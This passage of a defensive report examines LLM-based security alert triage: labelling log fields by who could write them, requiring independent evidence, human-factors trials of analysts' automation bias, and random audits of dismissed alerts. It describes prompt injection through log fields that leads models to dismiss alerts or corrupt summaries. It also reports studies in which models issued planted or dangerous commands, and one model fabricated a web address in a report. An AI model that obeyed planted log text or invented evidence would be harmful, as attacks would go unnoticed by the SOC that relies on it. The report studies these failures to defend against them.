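The software that collects logs can label each field by who could have written it, before the model sees the record. *NLLog* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual log events, separates a log message's fixed wording, which is built into the program, from the values filled in, such as addresses and file names, which an attacker can influence. A triage system needs finer categories, for example:

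| Evidence | Who can write it | Use in a dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Requested page, visitor's program name, attempted user name | Anyone who can reach the server | Never supports one |
| Command line, file path, stated reason for emergency access | Whoever controls the account or machine | Only as a claim to check |
| Fixed wording and time of a log record | The logging program | Supports one unless the machine may be compromised |
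| Device inventory, on-call rota, approved changes | Administrators, on a separate system | Supports one if the entry is older than the activity |

The labels have to change once an attacker may control the machine. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which proposes tamper-evident logs for AI agents, acknowledges that its system can protect entries written before a full takeover but can't guarantee the truth of later ones. A SOC should therefore copy records to another system immediately, and treat anything a machine writes after it comes under suspicion as written by the attacker.

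Pandey and Bhujang tested a simple version of this defence. They put every field between tags and told the model that the contents were untrusted, without distinguishing fields by who could have written them. Imitated formatting changed labels 17% of the time with or without the tags, but its success rate on summaries fell from 96% to 75% when the tags were used. Pandey and Bhujang also recommend, but did not test, showing the origin of each field throughout the interface and escaping its contents so that planted punctuation can't be mistaken for the structure of the log.

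Before labelling fields, a SOC needs to know which ones reach the model, because a SIEM may cut or rewrite some of them. *Poisoning the SOC*, a 2026 conference poster by Seymour, describes tests of this on a production SIEM, but its abstract gives no figures.

Filters that look for suspicious wording are a poor substitute for labels. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted 32 texts in cloud logs and scanned them with two commercial filters and one open-source one. No filter detected more than one of the texts, although the filters detected the same texts outside the logs.

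Cleaning the logs more thoroughly may work better in some settings. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) used false log data to trick agents that maintain IT systems into making harmful repairs. They also built a tool that cleans the data before the agents read it. The tool reliably blocks these attacks, according to The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025). Triage is probably harder to protect this way, because the model often needs the attacker's text to recognise the attack.

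### Requiring facts the attacker could not have written

The fixed policy can require at least one supporting fact from a source the attacker could not have written to, because knowing where a claim came from doesn't settle whether it is true. AIDA requires positive evidence for a harmless explanation, but that standard is too weak here because an explanation planted by the attacker looks like positive evidence.

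Suppose the command line in the certutil alert mentions a nightly backup. Under this rule, the mention is not evidence that the command is legitimate. Software looks up the backup schedule on a separate system and checks that it lists this command, on this machine, at this hour, in an entry older than the alert. If any check fails, the alert goes to an analyst. A ticket number counts only if the ticket exists, someone other than the account's user approved it, and it covers the activity. Ordinary software can make these comparisons without a language model that planted text could mislead.

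A SOC could also have the model reinvestigate each alert it dismissed, with every attacker-writable field hidden. If the model then escalates the alert, the dismissal depended on those fields. This needs a second investigation for each dismissal, and it would send analysts some harmless alerts because the only evidence that they were harmless was in the hidden fields.

None of the studies above tested this requirement against an attacker, but some indirect evidence suggests independent facts help. In Canale's simulation, flash-lite kept 30% of all attacks when it could see people's roles, working hours and registered devices, and 21% when it could not, with the same number of false alarms.

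Attackers can also tamper with the records used for checking. *HunterAgent* (2026) describes a system that reconstructs attacks from several log sources. When the attacker added false network records equal to 5% of a machine's daily volume, the system's precision fell from 90.4% to 81.7%, but its recall fell by only about one point. When 10% of the process records in one source were missing instead, recall fell from 81.5% to 76.9%. Missing records may be the greater danger when a model decides whether to dismiss an alert, because models already tend to treat an empty search as a sign that nothing is wrong.

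The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) proposes a consistency check in which software scores how much a system's metrics, traces and logs disagree, then compares the score with a limit set beforehand on clean data. The survey warns that related sensors can agree and still be wrong. Two logs from the same compromised machine should therefore count as one source.

The requirement also depends on good documentation. Alerts from NCSA's undocumented test scanner would have gone to analysts every time until someone registered it.

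### Several independent alerts per attack

Planted text that gets one alert dismissed gains the attacker little if another alert from the same attack reaches an analyst. Canale also ran the persistent attacker against the complete pipeline with Gemini 4. In each of seven attacks, the attacker wrote explanations into every field it controlled and had four rounds to improve them. Gemini 4 dismissed the targeted alert in two attacks, but both attacks had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence, so no cases were lost. Seven attacks are too few to show much, since the result is compatible with a true loss rate of up to 35%.

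The benefit depends on how independent the alerts are. If the same false explanation works on every one of them, extra alerts don't help.

Three rules that read the same command line add little protection. A rule on the command line, another on traffic measured by network equipment and a third on a file server's access records add much more, because the attacker would have to explain away evidence from three systems. When a SOC tests known attacks, it can count the alerts that rest on records the attacker didn't write. The count will sometimes be zero, since some attacks raise only a few alerts.

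Grouping alerts can remove this protection. If software merges an attack's alerts into one incident and the model gives a single verdict, one false explanation can hide the whole attack. A SOC could have the model judge each alert separately and merge the alerts only when showing them to analysts. Canale did not test this arrangement.

### Raw records beside summaries

A reviewer who reads only the model's summary can't tell what it left out. In the May 2026 study, imitated formatting corrupted 96% of summaries and 17% of labels when there were no defences. With a fixed list of answers, it corrupted 38% of summaries and 16% of labels. The corrupted summaries rarely labelled the attack explicitly as harmless. Most omitted it, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, so software that checks only for explicit harmless labels would have missed nearly all of them.

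Commercial products can have the same weakness. LevelBlue, a security company, published a researcher's account of a Microsoft product summarising Windows event logs that contained planted text. Microsoft decided the problem did not need an immediate fix.

Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the fields behind any verdict that an alert is harmless, and that reviewers see where each piece of text came from. A SOC can also have ordinary software, rather than the model, choose which records to display, because a misled model may pick misleading records. The display could start with the records that triggered the rule, shown in full, with the fields an attacker can write to marked. The measurements show only that summaries are easy to corrupt. Neither Pandey and Bhujang nor Canale tested whether reviewers catch more attacks when they also see the raw records.

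### No tools that change systems

Planted text can do immediate harm if the model can act on it. In LogJack, Shah gave eight models tools for running commands on cloud systems and asked them to investigate logs that contained planted commands. Test software intercepted every command, so none ran. When the prompt allowed fixes, the models issued the planted command in 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) of trials. When the prompt told them only to report, seven of the eight issued it in at most 2% of trials, but Llama still issued it in 30%.

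A model that noticed the planted text could still issue dangerous commands. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged the text in 80% of trials but issued a dangerous command in 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19% of trials. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of trials even on harmless logs. Shah identified dangerous commands by simple pattern matching, so these counts are approximate.

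Shah recommends read-only tools and human approval for every change, but tested neither. Read-only tools hardly need an experiment to justify them, but the SOC has to confirm that the model's credentials are read-only. It should also restrict searches that query outside services, since planted text could cause the model to include internal data in a query.

Restricting a model to read-only tools doesn't prevent it from wrongly dismissing alerts. In the May 2026 study, GPT-4o-mini had no tools, and planted text still changed its labels. When an alert's main evidence is in fields an attacker can write to, a SOC can let the model collect the records and have an analyst decide whether to dismiss the alert.

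## How analysts behave when they see the model's verdict

Analysts who review a model's work usually see its verdict before they form their own, which exposes them to automation bias. Liu and Gao explain in their summary of the human-factors research that people make two kinds of error with automation: they follow incorrect advice, and they overlook problems it did not flag. An analyst who accepts a wrong dismissal makes both errors.

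### Microsoft's randomised trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured how seeing the agent's verdict affected 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. The agent, a Microsoft product, sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. It normally dismisses the emails it classifies as harmless, and analysts see only the rest.

Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

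- **Control** (52 analysts) received the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI.
- **Aware** (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue.
- **Blind** (59 analysts) received the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts, the explanations or any mention of AI.

The emails came from a random sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so to test how analysts respond to errors, Bono reversed the verdict on ten malicious and five harmless emails and gave each an explanation from a similar email of the opposite type. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message came with the explanation for a genuine one.

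Each analyst judged a queue of 25 emails, five of them malicious. In every queue, the agent labeled one malicious email harmless and one harmless email malicious. Bono accurately told the Aware group that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct. Analysts who made a genuine effort earned $35 to $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. They got four points for each malicious email they judged correctly and one for each harmless email.

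Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono calculated this figure by counting only the emails that the agent had flagged, as if it had dismissed the others. Leaving out the unflagged emails accounts for 83% of the gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations account for the remaining 17%. The size of the gain is not surprising, because when 11.8% of emails are malicious, an analyst without the agent has to read between eight and nine emails to find each malicious one, while an analyst with a perfect agent reads only one. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1 times.

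The results for individual emails say more about automation bias. The table shows how often analysts called each type of email malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% | No |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% | No |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14% | 35% | Yes |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted error) | 54% | 83% | Yes |

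The Aware group missed 46% of the attacks that the agent had labeled harmless (about 26 of 56 analysts), while the control group missed 17% of the same kind of email (about 9 of 52). With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from 12 to 46 percentage points.

The agent's false alarms had no clear effect. Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, noting that the Aware group spent 53% longer on malicious emails (2.8 minutes against 1.9). The paper gives these times in seconds, but they match its totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes. This conclusion is a little too confident, because the results are also compatible with an increase of up to 25 points in how often analysts accept false alarms. Still, the pattern resembles Liu and Gao's finding that false assurances misled language models more than false alarms did.

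### Bias or reasonable caution

The agent's harmless verdicts made analysts less willing to call any email malicious. This increased their missed attacks by 29 points, but it also reduced their false alarms by 21 points. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate how well people distinguish two things from how readily they raise an alarm. The first is

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged),

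where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. For the emails that the agent had called harmless, d′ was about 1.3 in the control group and 1.2 in the Aware group. Seeing the verdict therefore seems to have changed mainly how readily analysts raised an alarm.

Some of that change was a sensible response to the incentives. Under the points system, an analyst should call an email malicious when the probability p of an attack satisfies 4p > 1 − p, which means p is above 0.2. The Aware analysts knew that a harmless verdict was wrong only 5% of the time. To raise the probability of an attack from 5% to 20%, they needed evidence nearly five times as likely to come from a malicious email as from a harmless one.

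A SOC should want its analysts to be much more suspicious than this. In the earlier cost example, an attack probability of one in 8,000 was enough to justify a review, and 5% is 400 times that. The trial can't show whether analysts would have caught more of the agent's errors if a missed attack had cost them more.

### Two readings of the same result

When the agent wrongly judged attacks harmless, analysts who saw its verdict still caught 54% of them, and a control group that did not see it caught 83%. Without a review, nobody would have caught any. These results suggest that a SOC should keep reviewing alerts the agent judges harmless but hide the verdict from analysts. Bono argues against reviewing these alerts at all, because analysts mostly agree with the verdict, so the reviews take time and add little protection.

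Suppose an agent dismisses 1,000 emails and 50 of them are malicious, the same share as in the trial. Applying the trial's rates and review times gives roughly these results:

| Type of review | Attacks caught (of 50) | Harmless emails escalated (of 950) | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdict visible | 27 | 130 | 30 hours |
| Verdict hidden | 42 | 330 | 40 hours |

Analysts catch about 15 more attacks when the verdict is hidden, but they also raise 200 more false alarms and spend ten more hours on the work. Hiding the verdict is probably worthwhile for phishing emails that could give an attacker a foothold in the company.

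The value of any review depends on how many attacks the agent dismisses. Bono planted errors to give the agent 80% precision and recall, close to what Microsoft measured internally on large samples. If 11.8% of emails are malicious, about 2.7% of those that such an agent calls harmless are attacks. At $20 a review, the cost rule then makes reviewing them worthwhile whenever a missed attack costs more than about $1,400 if reviewers see the verdict, or $900 if they don't. These thresholds leave out the cost of following up reviewers' false alarms, but a two-minute review should also cost much less than $20. Microsoft's recommendation therefore makes sense only if the agent misses far fewer attacks than the company's measurements suggest, or if the missed attacks do little harm.

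The balance is different when attacks are very rare. If one dismissed alert in 10,000 came from an attack, reviewers with the control group's error rates would raise about 4,200 false alarms for each attack they caught. No SOC could review every dismissal with that many false alarms, so SOCs have to choose which dismissals people check.

### How far to trust the trial

Bono works for Microsoft, and the study tests Microsoft's own product. Random assignment and planted errors make it much stronger than the usual vendor survey, but the result on missed attacks comes from one planted error per analyst, drawn from a pool of ten emails. The agent had originally classified those emails correctly, and attacks that really fool an agent may also be harder for people to spot, so the control group's 83% is probably optimistic.

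Bono also excluded 13 analysts who scored below 40%, including four from the control group and three from the Aware group. These exclusions don't explain the main result. Even if all four control analysts had missed the planted attack and all three Aware analysts had caught it, the miss rate would still have been 44% in the Aware group and 23% in the control group.

The order of the emails is a bigger problem. Aware analysts saw the planted attack among the last 20 emails, after the emails the agent had judged malicious, while the control group could see it at any point. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but saw no verdicts, so its results would show how much the order mattered, but the paper does not report how many planted attacks that group missed.

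Bono's claim that the agent does not reduce protection is also doubtful. With an 80% accurate agent and no review of the alerts it marked harmless, recall fell from 79% to 70%, or by 4 points after adjusting for experience. The drop was not statistically significant, but a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss. Even the adjusted drop is larger than the 3 points the paper gives as an example of an acceptable change.

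### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The trial covered about an hour of work with an unfamiliar tool. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) reports a much longer study of analysts at work, in which two doctoral students spent 14 months as tier-1 analysts in the SOC of a large university while building an assistant called the Companion. The Companion uses a locally hosted model and read-only tools to investigate an alert, then drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action for analysts, who make the final decision.

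In the last four months, experienced analysts could choose whether to use the Companion. The researchers examined 108 alerts that six analysts had run through it, three of whom handled 100 of them. The analysts often kept the Companion's evidence but changed its conclusion. They reused some or all of its text in 98 of their final reports (91%), but agreed with its verdict on only 72 alerts (67%) and kept its recommended action on 74 (69%).

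The table compares the verdicts. A few of the counts follow from other totals in the paper.

| Companion's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

Analysts agreed every time the Companion judged an alert harmless, which it did 38 times. Either the Companion was right each time, or the analysts missed some of its errors, as many did in Microsoft's trial. The study doesn't show which, because nobody independently reinvestigated the alerts.

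Analysts dismissed 26 of the 40 uncertain findings, usually because they knew something about the university that the Companion couldn't look up. One detection rule produced 15 of the 26. It fires when a computer connects to a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. Students at this university often set up tunnels on their own devices, though this would be odd in many companies. Analysts also had to add details about devices, users or network traffic by hand to 12 alerts after the Companion's searches found nothing.

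Local knowledge of this kind is useful, but it mostly shows that an alert is unlikely to be an attack. An attacker could also use a tunnel, so a SOC could record such facts where the model can retrieve them and still require a check on the particular device.

Analysts also deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty from 26 of the final reports. Anyone who audits those reports later will not know that the original drafts included these statements, so the SOC should keep the drafts as well.

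### Evidence that analysts can check quickly

At first, the Companion reported its lookup results as text. The text was accurate, but analysts would not rely on it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, they used the Companion on only three of the alerts in the study. The researchers then had the software open the page behind each lookup and attach a screenshot. In the last four weeks, analysts used the Companion on 48% of all the SOC's alerts. They kept at least one screenshot in 95 of the 105 later reports.

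Banstola and colleagues attribute much of the increase to easier checking. A language model can invent a sentence about a lookup, but the screenshots came from ordinary software that the model didn't control. The revised report layout and the extra time analysts had to get used to the tool may also have contributed.

A genuine screenshot can still support a wrong conclusion. In one case, an alert included a link to a malware sample as background on the detection rule. The Companion looked up the sample and reported it as if it were on the university's computer. A screenshot of that lookup would have shown that the malware existed, but not that the computer had it. Analysts also need to check that the evidence comes from the right machine and time.

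High reuse of the Companion's drafts is poor evidence that the reports were correct. Analysts chose which alerts to give the Companion, and Banstola and colleagues caution that its reasoning influenced them, so they were not independent judges of its accuracy. Layout also seems to have affected reuse. The typical final report reused 70% of the draft on the 38 alerts that used the original instructions, and 94% with a version that changed only the layout, though that version covered just 15 alerts.

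The analysts caught some serious errors. One of the Companion's reports included a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst discovered the fabrication by asking where the address had come from. The researchers rightly see this as a sign of vigilance, but the example doesn't show how many fabrications went unquestioned. Analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 alerts.

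The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but this estimate is hard to verify without timings for manual work. One of them said near the end that they no longer worked on alerts without it. That reliance could eventually weaken the skills they need to check it.

### What practitioners worry about

Many practitioners expect analysts to stop checking the model's verdicts. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC staff from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. They asked each to rate five risks of language models: hallucination, bias, declining performance over time, data leaks and over-reliance. Over-reliance received the highest rating in almost all the interviews, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

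The participants mostly blamed human factors for over-reliance. Time pressure and exhaustion make it tempting to accept a ready answer, and inexperienced analysts find it harder to notice errors. People may also feel less responsible for a decision they share with a machine. One SOC manager described how review gradually disappears after the model works well for a while, someone skips a check, and skipping becomes a habit. A few participants admitted that they did not always verify the output.

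The ranking reflects the opinions of people who volunteered for a study about language models, and the researchers chose the five risks. It doesn't measure how often either problem causes a missed attack, but it fits Microsoft's trial, in which the planted errors did harm only when analysts accepted them.

*Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 892 Reddit posts from security forums and found that some practitioners limited the models' autonomy because the output was unreliable and took effort to check. This is reasonable when checking is slow, but it offers little protection once a model has been right for so long that people stop checking.

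### Explanations and confidence displays

Explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, according to Liu and Gao's summary of research on AI-assisted decisions in other fields. They reduce it when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. In triage, a link to the decisive log record makes checking easier, but a well-written paragraph may only make the verdict more persuasive. One engineer whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed similarly warned that a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer.

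The controlled evidence from security work is thin. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 analysts and 12 students with an IT security background triage 16 simulated alerts each, with four styles of explanation:

| Explanation shown | Correct verdicts | Average time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasons | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
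| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasons were the fastest to use, but novices tended to trust them too much. The third style might state that the alert would have had a lower priority if the sender's address were not on a threat list. It gives analysts something specific to check, which may explain why it did better than written reasons alone.

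The differences are encouraging but preliminary. Every participant saw an AI recommendation with an explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. It also combines missed attacks and false alarms in one accuracy figure. Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites an earlier field result in which analysts rarely used a deployed explainable-AI tool and it did not improve their accuracy.

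In *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025), 34 people used a chatbot to help them identify phishing emails. Definite answers made the odds of people following its advice about 4.8 times higher, and people tended to accept confident answers even when they were wrong. Across that task and a second one on network intrusions, with 24 participants, the advice led people to correct 28 wrong answers and change eight correct answers to wrong ones. People also ignored correct advice 14 times. The chatbots helped overall, but none of the participants in the intrusion task was a professional analyst, and the models, Llama 2 and GPT-4, are now old.

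*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* reports that in simulated SOC work, the phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts pushed people towards either over-reliance or lasting scepticism. Such effects could be a problem for models like Canale's small one, which was equally confident in every answer.

One proposal is to show analysts a recommendation based on how serious each type of error is, alongside the confidence score. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) tested this idea in a simulation and found that poorly designed confidence displays increased missed attacks. But the simulation had no human analysts. It assumed that people who saw the poor display would escalate only alerts with a score of at least 0.7, instead of the usual 0.5, and a higher threshold can only increase the number of missed attacks.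 The proposal is sensible but still needs to be tested with real analysts.

### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Liu and Gao note that asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance. The evidence comes from AI-assisted decisions in other fields, and none of the SOC studies discussed here tested this practice. Microsoft's study comes closest, because analysts in its control group decided without a verdict, but they never saw one afterwards.

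In a SOC, the analyst would see the alert and the log records, then write down a verdict and a short reason before the software showed the model's verdict. If the two verdicts differed, the analyst could look for a fact that settled the question, such as an approved change that explained the activity. This might remove many of the false alarms that analysts working without the agent raised in Microsoft's trial.

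Analysts may simply switch to the model's verdict once they see it. The SOC should therefore keep the analyst's verdicts from before and after seeing the model's, and require new evidence before anyone changes "malicious" to "harmless". It could also compare the two verdicts on test alerts with known answers, to see whether revealing the model's verdict corrects more errors than it causes.

Even when the verdict is hidden, an analyst can guess it if the model chose which records to display and all of them are reassuring. This is another reason to let ordinary software select the records. The analyst should also be able to run further searches.

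Deciding on an alert before seeing the model's verdict takes nearly as long as triage without a model, so doing this for every alert would cancel most of the time savings. It makes more sense for the dismissals that a SOC selects for review, where the purpose is to find the model's mistakes.

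## Choosing which dismissed alerts people review

If a SOC checks only the alerts its model escalates, its recorded miss rate is zero whatever the true rate is, because it never finds the attacks the model dismissed. To measure the true rate, people have to review some of the dismissed alerts, and what they can learn depends on how they choose which ones to review.

### Verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem with screening tests. Patients with an abnormal scan usually have a biopsy and patients with a normal scan usually don't, so cancers that the scan missed rarely appear in the data. Researchers call this verification bias. Checking only the positive results makes a test seem to miss less disease than it does, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 112 studies in major medical journals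 that found verification bias in 54% of them.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. A correction by the statisticians Begg and Greenes divides the number of cancers found in each group by the share of that group biopsied. This gives 67 detected cancers and 50 missed ones, so the scan's true detection rate was probably about 57%.

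The same correction works for triage:

estimated miss rate = M ÷ (M + E),

where M is the number of missed attack alerts that reviewers found, divided by the share of dismissals they reviewed, and E is the same calculation for escalated alerts.

The correction becomes unstable when reviewers find few misses. If the 40 biopsies of patients with normal scans had found one cancer instead of five, the estimated detection rate would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that standard corrections are inadequate for screening programmes, which by design miss few cases.

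Triage is harder still because attacks are so rare. The careful system in the earlier example escalated 16 attack alerts and dismissed four, a miss rate of 20%. Those four were among 9,200 dismissals. If analysts review a random 300 of those dismissals, they will find no attack 88% of the time, and the SOC will estimate a miss rate of zero. If they find one, the SOC will estimate 31 missed attack alerts and a miss rate of 66%. No result of this audit can give an estimate near the true 20%.

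### Why the choice has to be random

The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that only the test result affects who gets checked. But an analyst may reopen a dismissed alert because an employee phoned about a strange login, or because a colleague recognised the attacker's address. These alerts aren't typical of dismissals, so a miss rate calculated from them could be far too high or too low.

Machine-learning researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it can make a misleading model look useful. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from a heart tracing whether a patient needed a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Doctors know this only for patients they select for an invasive test. Among those patients, the models scored between 0.74 and 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is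 perfect ranking. Among untested patients, they scored between 0.38 and 0.48, worse than chance, at predicting serious heart problems within 30 days.

Schubert and colleagues attribute this to the doctors' choices. Doctors order the invasive test for a patient with a normal tracing only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal tracing can therefore be associated with disease, and the models learned that pattern. The researchers measured a different outcome in untested patients, which may explain part of the drop. However, models trained only on forms of the disease that show up clearly on a tracing still scored about 0.7.

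A SOC that trained or tested its model on reopened alerts could make the same mistake. It can't fully correct for this afterwards, because nobody recorded every reason for reopening an alert. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that adjustment fails when an unrecorded factor affects both the selection and the outcome. Most corrections also require every case to have some chance of selection, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes. An audit should therefore draw its sample with ordinary software that gives every dismissal a known, nonzero chance of selection.

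### Approval, audit or no review

A SOC can have an analyst approve each dismissal before it takes effect, audit a sample afterwards, or review none of them.

| Arrangement | Delay | Analyst time | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before dismissal | Every alert waits for an analyst | One review per dismissal | Any missed attack the analyst recognises |
| Audit afterwards | None for the dismissal, but hours or days before anyone notices a miss | Set by the size of the sample | Missed attacks in the sample, and mistakes the model keeps repeating |
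| No review | None | None | Nothing, unless another alert or an outsider reveals the attack |

Approval is the only arrangement that can catch most missed attacks in time to stop them. But it takes nearly as much work as triage without a model, and it works less well if analysts see the model's verdict first, as Microsoft's trial showed. It makes most sense for alert types where a single missed attack would do serious harm.

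An audit mainly helps the SOC correct a mistake before the model repeats it. It usually comes too late to stop the attack it finds. In the database break-in at NCSA, the attacker was scanning other machines within two minutes, so a weekly audit would not have helped that night.

Microsoft's phishing agent works without review, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. His case against reviews applies only to reviewers who can see the verdict. The backlog of unread alerts is a better argument for working without review. Fuchs (2026) writes in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. A model that reads them can only help, provided the SOC doesn't count them as checked. Ndichu and colleagues define the uninvestigated rate as the share of alerts on which no analyst has made a decision, so an alert that only a model has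 dismissed still counts as uninvestigated.

It is unclear how many SOCs audit their models' dismissals, or how often. Stellar Cyber's 99.7% is a rate of agreement with analysts, so it doesn't show what share of dismissals customers recheck in normal use. A buyer should ask vendors what that share is, how the sample is chosen, and how many of the rechecked dismissals were wrong.

### What a random sample can find

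Suppose one of 10,000 dismissed alerts came from an attack. A random sample of 2%, or 200 alerts, has a 2% chance of including it. If reviewers recognise 80% of the attacks they see, their chance of finding this one is 1.6%. The SOC would have to review 9,500 dismissed alerts just to have a 95% chance of including it in the sample.

Random audits are least likely to find quiet attacks, which raise few alerts. If the model dismissed 20 alerts from the same attack, a 2% random sample would include at least one of them about a third of the time. If it dismissed only three, the sample would include at least one about 6% of the time.

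An audit that finds no missed attacks is also weak evidence that there are none. *Missing data as data* attributes the rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Under this rule, if an event never occurs in n cases, the upper 95% limit on its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. This approximates the calculation used earlier for test alerts. After 300 reviews without a miss, the limit is about 1%, so 10,000 dismissals could still contain about 100 missed attacks.

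*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical trials to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before reporting none. The same question applies when reviewers find no attacks among dismissed alerts. If they recognise only 80% of attacks, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × 300), or 1.25%.

Random samples are much better at detecting a major failure. If a broken log source caused the model to dismiss 200 attack alerts among 10,000 dismissals, a 2% sample would include at least one of those attacks 98% of the time.

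### Reviewing some groups more heavily

A SOC can find more misses with the same number of reviews by concentrating on dismissals that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if wrong. In this method, called stratified sampling, the software sorts the dismissals into groups and draws a random sample from each. An alert that fits several groups goes into the first one that applies. The numbers below are illustrative.

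| Group | Dismissals | Reviewed | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second model disagreed | 200 | 200 | 100% | 1 |
| Critical servers and administrator accounts | 600 | 120 | 20% | 5 |
| New or rarely triggered rules | 1,200 | 120 | 10% | 10 |
| All others | 8,000 | 160 | 2% | 50 |

Suppose these 10,000 dismissals include ten attack alerts: five in the first group, two in the second, one in the third and two in the last. The 600 reviews would include 5.5 of them on average, compared with 0.6 if all 600 were drawn at random. If the ten were spread evenly across all the dismissals, both methods would average 0.6. Poorly chosen groups therefore reduce the expected number below what random sampling would give only if the attack alerts are concentrated in the groups that the SOC samples lightly.

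The SOC then has to weight each miss by one divided by the alert's chance of selection, so each miss found among critical servers counts as five. If reviewers find four misses in the first group, one in the second and none elsewhere, the estimate is 4 × 1 + 1 × 5 = 9 missed attack alerts. Without weights, five misses in 600 reviews would give an estimate of 83 among 10,000 dismissals.

The estimate of nine is very uncertain. Although 160 reviews of the largest group found no missed attack alerts, the group could still contain about 150, and finding just one would have raised the estimate by 50. Concentrating reviews on risky groups makes the estimate for the largest group less precise, so the SOC shouldn't reduce the sample there too far.

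Disagreement between models is probably the most useful way to group dismissed alerts for review, if the second opinion is different enough. Rerunning the same model would often reveal nothing, as in Canale's tests, but different ways of investigating did disagree in ALERT-BENCH. Direct-Prompt missed 91 attack alerts, and at least one of the other four approaches escalated 65 of them (71%). There would have been at most about 200 disputed dismissals in total, so about a third or more were attacks. That benchmark had many more attacks than a normal queue, and running four more investigations on every dismissal costs money. Still, a SOC that can afford a second approach should review the disagreements first.

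### Seeded alerts

Audits can't measure the miss rate well when attacks are rare, because reviewers find too few of them. For the careful system, 300 reviews without a miss would have been compatible with 92 missed attack alerts, or a miss rate as high as 85%. Seeded alerts avoid this problem because the SOC already knows that every one should be escalated. If the model dismisses none of 60 seeded alerts, the upper limit on its miss rate for those attack types is about 5%.

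Any test of the miss rate needs a separate set of alerts for each attack type. If a SOC mixes six types in a set of 60 alerts, with ten of each, a model that catches all ten alerts of one type could still have a miss rate of 26% for that type.

The model searches the logs before it decides, so each seeded alert needs realistic supporting records. The easiest way to get them is to carry out the attack on a machine set aside for testing. The list of seeded alerts should be stored outside the SIEM. If a field in the alert marked it as a test, the model could detect the mark, and an attacker who discovered it could copy it. At least one person on duty needs access to the list so that the team doesn't shut down a server because of a test.

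The SOC can also test the reviewers by adding the same alerts to the review queue, whatever the model decided, and recording how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognise 48 of 60, the SOC can use 80% as their detection rate in its calculations instead of guessing.

### Why reviewers miss rare attacks

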